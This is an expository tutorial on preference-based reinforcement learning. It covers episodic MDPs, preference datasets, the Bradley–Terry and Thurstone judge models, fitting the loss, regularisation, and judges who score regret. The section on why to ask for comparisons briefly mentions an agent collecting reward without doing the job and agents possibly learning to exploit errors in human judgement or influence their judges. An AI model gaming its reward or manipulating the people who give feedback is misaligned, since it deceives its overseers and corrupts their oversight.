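# Training an agent on pairs of attempts ranked by a judge

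## The setting and where it came from

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent from comparisons instead of scores. An agent is any program that acts step by step in an environment, such as a robot's controller, a program that plays a video game, or a language model writing a reply. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge instead looks at pairs of attempts at a task and picks the better one in each pair, and the agent learns from these choices. The judge can be a person, a language model, or a program with access to the true reward.

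Researchers first tried the approach on small robots and simulated control problems. Language model developers now use it widely to fit models to particular tasks and to make their replies safer and more helpful.

### The task

The usual description of the task is an episodic Markov decision process. "Episodic" means that the work divides into separate runs, each with a beginning and an end. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, write the process as six items:

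$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, T, \mu)$$

A delivery robot that leaves a depot with three parcels for three different doors can illustrate all six.

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state of the robot is its position together with the parcels it still carries.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions: drive one square in some direction, or put a parcel down.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Usually the robot ends up where it steered, but now and then somebody blocks the corridor and it stays where it was.
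- $r(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a number between 0 and 1. The robot earns 1 for putting a parcel down at the right door and 0 for everything else.
- $T$ is the largest number of steps in a run, say 200.
- $\mu$ is the probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The robot's state therefore has to include its parcels, because its position alone does not determine what it can still deliver.

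A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent acts. It gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. One full run under a policy is an attempt, which papers call a trajectory:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$$

The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, $r(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$. Two attempts by the same policy from the same start can differ, since chance enters both through the policy and through the environment. What the agent should find is a policy with the highest return on average:

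$$\pi^{\star} \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\mu, \pi, P)} \left[ r(\tau) \right]$$

Many papers, including *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), also shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$. With a fixed maximum length, the sum of rewards stays finite without this factor.

The policy's contribution to the probability of an attempt matters for training. Alfano and colleagues write it as $\pi(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The full probability also includes a factor for the starting state and one for each transition, which the agent cannot calculate without knowing $\mu$ and $P$. It can always calculate $\pi(\tau)$ by running its network on the recorded states and multiplying the probabilities of the recorded actions.

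### Attempts, verdicts and the preference dataset

Suppose the robot makes three attempts from the same start. It delivers all three parcels in attempt A, two in B and none in C, so the returns are 3, 2 and 0. The robot does not receive these numbers. A judge watches the attempts two at a time and, if the judge makes no mistakes, prefers A to B, A to C and B to C.

A preference dataset is a collection of such results. Each entry is a triple of a starting state, the chosen attempt and the rejected attempt, with the subscripts $w$ for "win" and $l$ for "lose":

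$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_0^i, \tau_w^i, \tau_l^i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

For the robot, $N$ is 3 and the entries are $(s_0, A, B)$, $(s_0, A, C)$ and $(s_0, B, C)$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ attempts, so an expert who ranks twenty attempts provides 190 judged pairs.

The triples record the order of the returns but not the distances between them. If B had earned 0.1 instead of 2, the dataset would be the same. This matters because the goal is a high average return, which depends on those distances. If one policy always produces attempt B and another produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, a judge who compares one attempt from each will prefer the second policy's attempt 60% of the time. Counting wins would therefore favor the second policy, even though its expected return is 1.8 and the first policy's is 2.

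Inferring returns from verdicts requires an assumption about how the judge decides. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, treat the verdict on a pair as a random draw, because an expert can err, but do not specify the probabilities. Most later work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge's chance of picking the better attempt grows with the gap in return. The judge's mistakes are then informative, because wavering between two attempts is evidence that their returns are close.

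### What the agent has to do without

Alfano and colleagues assume that the agent knows neither the reward function $r$ nor the transition probabilities $P$, and that it cannot gather any data beyond $\mathcal{D}$. This last restriction makes the training offline, meaning that the agent learns from a fixed set of attempts and verdicts collected beforehand. In online training, the agent makes new attempts as it learns, and the judge compares those as well.

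If none of A, B and C went through the back corridor, a delivery robot trained offline cannot find out whether that corridor is quicker. A robot trained online can drive down it and let the judge compare the result with A. Online training takes more of the judge's time, however, and carries the risk of letting a half-trained machine try things.

Some studies hide less from the learner. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli withheld the reward but gave their learner a good simulator, so it could try any policy from any state. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag deliberately did without a simulator. They had in mind swarms of small, cheap robots. The computation needed to simulate such a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and manufacturing differences between the robots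 make the simulation inaccurate.

### Why ask for comparisons

Reward functions are hard to write, and Wirth and colleagues list four difficulties. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the job. A vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, for example, can cover the dirt instead of removing it. Second, designers often want the reward both to define the goal and to guide the agent towards it, and these purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when several things matter at once, someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how many late parcels are as bad as one scratched door.

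The obvious alternative is to give the agent demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward that would explain them. Kaufmann and colleagues raise several objections. Demonstrations generally do not determine a unique reward, the agent has trouble surpassing the person it learns from, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. Someone also has to be able to give a good demonstration, which nobody can do for the swarm. A person can hardly take the place of one robot among many, and usually nobody knows what the single robot should do, because the goal concerns the swarm as a whole.

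According to Akrour and colleagues, an expert who judges pairs only has to know which of two behaviours is more able to reach the goal. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues point out that an expert may recognise good behaviour in a complex robot without being able to produce it.

One drawback of comparisons is that a verdict on a pair carries at most one bit of information, however long the two attempts were. Comparisons also don't solve all four difficulties on the list. They spare the designer from inventing numbers, and a judge can reject every attempt in which the patient dies and never have to score the death. However, a method that later fits finite scores to the verdicts puts a finite penalty on death again. Comparisons also don't help with the vacuum cleaner if the judge watches through the same camera, because hidden dirt will fool the judge too. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing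 dispute about whether agents trained on human feedback learn to exploit errors in human judgement or to influence the people who give the feedback.

### From chess tournaments to language models

The statistics behind this kind of training date from the 1920s. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a way of placing things on a scale from paired comparisons. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo took up the problem of rating chess players in a tournament where some pairs meet more often than others. He gave each player an unknown strength, let the chance of winning depend on the two players' strengths, and looked for the strengths that made the actual results most probable. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924.

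Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the field as mostly dormant for about 25 years after Zermelo's paper, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of his work. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, also rest on this model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications to journal citations, wine tasting, animal behaviour, the ranking of universities and, more recently, language models. Researchers still study Zermelo's method of calculation. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) covers a set of variants, one of which may be faster than the original.

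Learning from a preference dataset is Zermelo's problem with attempts in place of players and returns in place of strengths. The one large difference is that a chess player plays many games, so a rating can be based on that player's own record, while an attempt may appear in only one pair. The learner therefore has to work out what about the states and actions made one attempt better, and apply that to attempts that no judge has compared.

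Before 2011, most work on teaching agents by human feedback had people give numerical rewards, advise on actions or criticise them. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the preference-based approach to two papers that arrived at it independently that year. One was the swarm paper by Akrour and colleagues. In their method, the robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, the program fitted an estimate of the return to the rankings, and the robot used the estimate to search for a better policy to demonstrate next. The program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, and the estimate was a weighted sum of the fraction of time the robot spent in each. Akrour and colleagues tried this on one robot in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements. They thought a usable method could ask an expert for a few dozen rankings, or a couple of hundred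 at most.

In the other paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked the actions available in a given state instead of whole attempts. The paper showed that an agent could learn from rankings, but did not establish where the rankings would come from. Wilson and colleagues later pointed out that the method still relied on a known reward function and involved no exchange with an expert.

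Two papers in 2012 aimed to learn more from each question put to the expert. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the program chose its next demonstration by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for it to learn a competent policy on two test problems, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill and a simulated course of cancer treatment. Wilson and colleagues shortened what the expert had to watch by pairing short clips of behaviour that started from the same state. Most clips were ten steps long, but those on a simulated bicycle ran to 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding.

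In the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, the expert was a program that compared each clip with what a hand-designed, nearly optimal policy would have done. It answered with some random error, as their mathematical model assumed. The results are therefore good evidence that the algorithm works when the judge fits the model, but they provide no evidence about human judges.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, then applied the approach to deep neural networks, with people as judges. Researchers later applied it to language models, where the prompt is the starting state, each word or piece of a word that the model writes is an action, and two replies to the same prompt are a pair of attempts. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback", or RLHF, came in only at this stage, at first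 as another label for the same idea. Many authors now use it more broadly, for corrections, scores and comments as well as comparisons. Alfano and colleagues have since gone back to simulated robots to compare training methods, because the true return of every attempt is available there but not in conversation.

There are two main ways to train a policy on such data. Standard RLHF first trains a network, called a reward model, on the verdicts so that it can score new attempts, then trains the policy on those scores with ordinary reinforcement learning. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

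## The Bradley–Terry model of the judge

The Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to estimate the distances between attempts that a preference dataset leaves out. It gives each attempt $\tau$ a score $R(\tau)$, and the probability of a verdict depends on the difference between two scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

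The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, which is 1/2 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The score is usually the return, so $R(\tau) = r(\tau)$, though *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also considers judges who score attempts by regret, the expected return that an attempt's decisions gave up.

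The delivery robot's attempts A, B and C had returns of 3, 2 and 0, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(1) \approx 73\%, \qquad P(B \succ C) = \sigma(2) \approx 88\%, \qquad P(A \succ C) = \sigma(3) \approx 95\%$$

This kind of judge wrongly prefers B to A in 27 of 100 comparisons, and C to A in 5.

These mistakes change the earlier comparison between a policy that always produces B and one that produces A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers the second policy's attempt about 49% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.73 + 0.4 \times 0.12$) instead of 60%, so the first policy, which has the higher expected return, now narrowly wins more comparisons. This is partly luck, because if the second policy produced A 63% of the time, it would win slightly more than half of the comparisons even though its expected return would be 1.89, still below the first policy's 2. Ranking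 policies by expected return requires the scores themselves.

Many texts write the model with positive strengths instead of scores, as Zermelo did for chess players: $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = p_1/(p_1 + p_2)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) converts between the two forms by setting $p = e^{R}$. The robot's attempts then have strengths of about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gap of one delivery is worth about 174 points.

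### Log-odds add along a chain

The odds of a verdict are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite verdict. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is exactly the gap in score:

$$\ln \frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)} = R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)$$

The model's most testable claim is that log-odds add up, because the gaps between returns do. The log-odds are 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C, so they must be $1 + 2 = 3$ for A over C. Someone who knows that the judge prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time can therefore predict, without seeing the returns, that the judge will prefer A to C 95% of the time.

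The Bradley–Terry model is also strict. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) treats it as a special case of a series of looser conditions. With the same two win rates, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The moderate version requires at least the smaller of the two rates, 73%, and the strong version at least the larger, 88%, whereas Bradley–Terry allows only 95%.

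Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, develop a test of whether verdicts fit a model of this kind. They split the verdicts in half, fit scores to one half, and measure how far the predicted win rates are from the actual ones in the other. To see how large a gap chance alone could produce, they simulate datasets that obey the model and take the gap that only 5% of them exceed.

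Makur and Singh applied the test to comparisons of chatbots from the LMSYS leaderboard, starting with the five chatbots that appeared most often and adding two at a time. About 10% of random splits exceeded the threshold for small sets, and about 60% did for 21 chatbots. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is accurate for groups of about nine. Some of the rise may occur because a larger set supplies more verdicts, which lets the test detect smaller misfits. The test also requires several verdicts on the same pair, so it can't be run on a dataset where each attempt appears in only one comparison.

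### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the judge's impression of each attempt equals the attempt's score plus a random error, and the judge picks the attempt with the higher impression. The errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that an error is below $x$ is $G(x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$.

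Write $d$ for the gap $R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)$. The judge picks $\tau_1$ whenever $\varepsilon_2 < d + \varepsilon_1$. If $\varepsilon_1$ has the value $x$, this happens with probability $G(x + d)$. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} G(x+d)\, G'(x)\, dx = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-e^{-x} e^{-d}\right) e^{-x} \exp\!\left(-e^{-x}\right) dx$$

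The substitution $u = e^{-x}$ leaves a simple exponential:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{-u(1 + e^{-d})}\, du = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

Researchers usually choose the Gumbel distribution for convenience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that it yields a closed formula for the choice probabilities.

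The derivation describes one judge who may answer differently when shown the same pair again. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the randomness to which person the researcher happens to ask. Showing some pairs to the same person twice can help distinguish these two sources of randomness, since a person with fixed opinions would give the same verdict both times.

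The model also follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard assumption in economics that doesn't involve noise (Makur and Singh, 2024, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*). Under this assumption, the odds of the judge picking A over B are the same whether or not C is also an option. With the strengths above, a judge choosing among all three picks A 70.5% of the time, B 26% and C 3.5%. The odds of A against B are 2.7 to 1, the same as when the judge sees only those two.

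### What the model assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions behind the model and warns that real verdicts often violate them. Four of these assumptions are worth checking separately.

In the Bradley–Terry model, every attempt has a single score. If the judge cares about both speed and scratched doors, that score must combine them with the same weights in every comparison. No set of scores fits a judge who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the score is the return, the judge must also weigh every step equally. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, includes a simulated short-sighted judge who breaks this rule by giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. A reward ten steps before the end of a clip then counts for about a third as much as the same reward at the end.

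Only the difference between the scores matters, so the order in which the judge sees the attempts should have no effect. But language models acting as judges often favour the attempt in a particular position, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects their verdicts for this before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. If being shown first adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time when A comes first and 65% when it comes second.

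Similarity can also break this assumption. If two attempts follow the same route and one scratches a door, a judge will spot the worse one almost every time. If they follow entirely different routes, the same small gap in quality is much harder to see. In the derivation, similar attempts share most of their errors, which cancel out when the attempts are compared.

The model assumes that verdicts are independent of each other. The 190 pairs that come from ranking twenty attempts are not independent, because misjudging one attempt can affect all 19 pairs that contain it. Treating them as 190 independent verdicts makes the fitted scores look more certain than they are. Independent verdicts also sometimes form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge who fits the model perfectly and compares three attempts in separate pairs will produce a circle about 6% of the time, so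 an occasional circle is not evidence against the model.

Errors vanish as the gap grows. At a gap of 10, the model allows one wrong verdict in about 22,000. People press the wrong button or look away far more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that their judges answered at random 10% of the time:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = 0.9\,\sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big) + 0.05$$

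Half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the error rate for an obvious pair levels off at 5%. Lee and colleagues simulated a harsher version in which the judge always recognizes the better clip but reports the other one 10% of the time.

### Other link functions

The logistic function is one of many possible link functions. Any function works if it rises steadily with the gap, equals 1/2 when the gap is zero, and gives the two opposite verdicts probabilities that add up to 1. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) trains an agent when the judge's link function is unknown.

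Thurstone's model of 1927 uses normally distributed errors. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the version in which the size of the error can differ between attempts:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two errors. A large $s$ can represent an attempt that is confusing to watch. The usual Bradley–Terry model has no parameter for this.

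A linear link is simpler still: $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big)$. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it in its theoretical analysis. With this link, a count of wins always ranks two policies correctly by expected return, because averaging the probabilities is the same as averaging the returns. However, the formula gives valid probabilities only when the returns differ by at most $1/(2c)$. If returns range from 0 to 3, $c$ can be at most 1/6. At that value, if attempts A, B and C have returns 3, 2 and 0, the judge prefers A to B 67% of the time, B to C 83% of the time, and A to C always.

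The links make different predictions about chains. Suppose that each of four judges prefers A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 88.1% of the time. Adding up the gaps under each link gives the third win rate:

| Judge | Predicted share of verdicts for A over C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 95.3% |
| Thurstone, equal error sizes | 96.4% |
| Linear | 100% (the formula gives 111%) |
| Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | 92.7% |

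Even if the other two rates were known exactly, telling Bradley–Terry from Thurstone with reasonable confidence would take more than a thousand verdicts on A and C. A few hundred would be enough to detect the judge who sometimes answers at random. At moderate gaps, the choice between logistic and normal errors is therefore mostly a matter of convenience, while the assumption about careless answers matters more in practice.

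### Scale

Multiplying all the robot's returns by ten gives A, B and C returns of 30, 20 and 0. The task and the best policy stay the same, but the judge in the model becomes almost error-free. The gap between A and B is now 10, so the judge gets that pair wrong about once in 22,000 comparisons instead of 27 times in 100.

To keep the judge's reliability separate from the units of the reward, many papers add a constant $\beta$:

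$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))\big)$$

Lee and colleagues call $\beta$ the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the judge picks either attempt with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity the judge stops making mistakes. We cannot separate $\beta$ from the size of the returns using verdicts alone, because only their product appears in the formula. A careful judge comparing attempts with small differences in return produces the same data as a careless judge comparing attempts with large ones. Fitted scores are therefore in units of the judge's noise. The ratios between differences in scores don't depend on those units, so B is still twice as far from C as it is from A, and this is enough to rank policies by expected return.

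The length of an attempt also affects the scale. If one clip earns 0.1 more per step than another, the gap is 1 over ten steps and 10 over a hundred. The model therefore implies that a judge who is wrong 27% of the time on the ten-step clips will almost never be wrong on the hundred-step clips. A judge whose attention wanders during a long clip will make more mistakes than the model predicts, so a reliability measured at one clip length may not hold at another.

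Judges also differ. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a separate multiplier, and verdicts from a judge with a multiplier near zero carry little weight. Only the ratios between the judges' multipliers can be estimated, so the framework fixes the overall scale by convention.

With an error-free judge, the verdicts carry no information about how much better one attempt is than the other. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) made use of this in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. They trained networks on problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where a program can measure every solution exactly. As a network improves, the differences between its solutions shrink, which weakens the training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the verdict on which route is shorter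 stays the same however small the difference.

Noise in the judge's verdicts hurts performance even when the model describes it correctly. Lee and colleagues tested two methods that fit a Bradley–Terry model to verdicts on clips. Both worked fairly well with an error-free judge but often did poorly with a judge at $\beta = 1$, which follows the formula exactly.

### Shift

Adding the same constant to every attempt's score doesn't change the probability of any verdict, because the constant cancels in the difference. Scores of 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 103, 102 and 100. Fitting a unique set of scores therefore requires another constraint. Makur and Singh make the scores sum to zero, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their fitted rewards to have an average of zero.

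If both attempts in every pair start from the same state, a different constant can be added to the scores for each starting state without changing the predicted verdicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this for language models, where the starting state is the prompt. These shifts don't harm training, because the agent never has to choose between prompts. Pan and colleagues show that they leave the best policy unchanged in their setting too. However, a score of 5 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 3 on another from the verdicts alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to set a threshold above which a reply counts as good enough.

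Adding a constant to the reward for every *step* is harmless only if the attempts are equally long. Suppose A takes 120 steps and B takes 80. An extra 0.1 per step adds 12 to A's return and 8 to B's, which widens the gap from 1 to 5. The open-source library imitation stops with an error by default when attempts differ in length, according to its documentation for *Preference Comparisons*. The documentation also warns that when an attempt ends can leak information about the reward.

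### From verdicts to a loss

Fitting the model means looking for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Let $\hat{R}_\phi(\tau)$ be the estimated score of an attempt, usually the sum of the rewards that a neural network with parameters $\phi$ assigns to its steps. Because the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product over its pairs:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\hat{R}_\phi(\tau_w^i) - \hat{R}_\phi(\tau_l^i)\big)$$

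Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign and dividing by $N$ then gives a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sigma\big(\hat{R}_\phi(\tau_w^i) - \hat{R}_\phi(\tau_l^i)\big)$$

This is logistic regression on differences in score. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the estimated gap $d$ is zero, 0.31 when the chosen attempt is ahead by 1, and 1.31 when it is behind by 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $-(1 - \sigma(d))$, so each pair raises the chosen attempt's score relative to the other's in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the opposite verdict. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore have little influence. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a verdict each way, which pulls the two scores together.

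Careless answers can also add a lot to the loss. Suppose the true gap between two attempts' scores is 10 and the judge picks the worse one by mistake. Under Bradley–Terry, that verdict adds 10 to the loss, and the easiest way to reduce the loss may be to move the scores of two very different attempts closer together. Under Thurstone's model, scaled to agree on A and B, the same verdict adds about 22. If the model allows for 10% random answers, a single verdict never adds more than 3.

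Whether the loss has a single best solution depends on what is being fitted. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, *Dueling RL* (2021) states that the log-likelihood with a penalty on the weights is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum. Neural networks have no such guarantee. When each attempt has its own free score, like a chess player's rating, the comparisons also have to link all the attempts together. If the judge has compared A with B and D with E, but has not compared any attempt in one pair with any in the other, the data don't determine the distance between the two pairs' scores. A network avoids this problem by scoring all attempts with the same parameters, so what it learns from A and B also affects the scores of D and E.

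For a single pair, the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the judge compares A and B 100 times and prefers A 73 times. Without the division by $N$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -73 \ln \sigma(d) - 27 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

Its derivative is $100\,\sigma(d) - 73$, which is zero when $\sigma(d) = 0.73$. The estimated gap is therefore

$$\hat{d} = \ln \frac{73}{27} \approx 0.99$$

The true gap is 1. After a hundred verdicts on one pair, the estimate is still quite uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44.

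### Unanimous verdicts

If the judge prefers A all 100 times, the loss is $-100 \ln \sigma(d)$, which is 0.67 at a gap of 5 and 0.005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum, so the estimated gap is infinite.

Such a run may be chance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% because there are only a few verdicts. With five verdicts, this happens about a third of the time. With one verdict per pair, the result is always unanimous. The robot's dataset, with one verdict each for A over B, A over C and B over C, gives infinite gaps between the three scores if they are unconstrained.

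Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example of the damage this can do. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The judge compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third option. If it does, the third option's fitted score is infinitely far above the first's, and a policy trained on the scores will choose the third option, whose true reward is 0. More data solves the problem if every pair keeps its share of the comparisons, because the estimates then converge to the true rewards. However, large preference datasets tend to contain many attempts that the judge has seen only once.

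The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for extreme solutions to the loss. With a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}d^2$ on the gap, the examples come out as follows:

| Verdicts for A | Estimated gap without penalty | Estimated gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 3.36 |

With the penalty, one verdict moves the estimate only a little, and a hundred unanimous ones move it a long way. The penalty hardly changes an estimate based on mixed verdicts. But it largely determines the gap when verdicts are few or unanimous, so its strength has to be chosen with care. Christiano and colleagues penalised the weights of their network instead of the gap. They held back some of the verdicts and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on those between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data.

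Allowing for random answers does not solve this problem. Each verdict's probability still rises with the gap, towards a ceiling of 95%, so the best estimate after a unanimous run is still infinite. After each pass through the dataset, Zhu and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing verdicts with softer ones based on the model's current predictions, so that pairs with few comparisons have little effect. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty that grows as the predicted probability approaches 1, which keeps the best estimate of the gap finite.

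According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, regularisation keeps reward models in standard RLHF from fitting the verdicts fully, so in practice their scores stay finite. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

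## Whether the judge scores outcomes or decisions

The logistic formula doesn't specify what the judge's score measures. For whole attempts, the natural choice is the return. But judges often watch clips because whole attempts take too long, and they may consider what came before or after the clip. Most work assumes that the judge adds up only the rewards inside the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox and five co-authors proposed that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were.

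### Three quantities a judge could compare

The formulas use two standard functions. The value $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent makes the best possible decisions. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes the best possible decisions after that. The two are equal if $a$ is the best action in $s$, and $Q^*$ is lower for any worse action.

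Let a clip $c$ run from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$, with reward $r_t$ at step $t$. The return within the clip is the sum of its rewards:

$$R(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t$$

The change in expected return also counts how far the agent's prospects improved or worsened:

$$\Delta(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0)$$

Regret adds up what each decision gave up:

$$\text{regret}(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

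Regret is zero if every action in the clip was a best action, and positive otherwise. Less regret is better, so the score in the logistic formula is minus the regret.

Two clips of a fast car near a brick wall show how much it matters whether the judge scores outcomes or decisions. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash when the clip starts, and the driver escapes with a scrape, the best outcome still possible. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a crash and 1 for a scrape.

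| | Car heading for the wall | Car that scrapes the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Return within the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Change in expected return | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

A Bradley–Terry judge who compares returns has a 73% chance of preferring the car that is about to crash. A judge who compares either of the other quantities almost always prefers the scrape.

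The models also disagree in more ordinary cases. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. A judge who compares returns therefore picks between the two clips at random, while a judge who compares regrets picks the one that moves towards the goal 98% of the time. Chess and football are similar, because nearly all the reward comes at the end or in a few rare moments.

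### When the three agree

In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always leads to the same result, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the formula for regret cancels all the intermediate values and leaves $-\Delta(c)$, so judging by regret gives the same verdicts as judging by change in expected return.

If both clips start in the same state, $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when the judge compares them. If both run to the end of the task, $V^*(s_k)$ is zero. When both conditions hold, only the rewards remain, so the change in expected return gives the same verdicts as the return. In a deterministic environment, all three models give the same verdicts on whole attempts that start in the same state.

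When chance does play a part, the difference between the two forward-looking quantities is luck:

$$\Delta(c) = -\text{regret}(c) + \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \big[ r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \big]$$

Each term of the last sum compares what happened after an action with what the agent could expect from it, so luck averages out to zero. Buying a lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 1 on average has a regret of 1, whether or not the ticket wins. A judge who compares outcomes will still prefer buying a winning ticket to not playing. Training on such verdicts with DPO can also reinforce bad decisions, because DPO makes the actions in the chosen attempt more likely relative to those in the rejected one, even if the chosen attempt succeeded by luck.

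### What unlimited verdicts would reveal

A model of the judge is identifiable if a learner with unlimited verdicts on every pair of clips of a given length could always work out which policies are best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that the regret model is identifiable and the return model is not.

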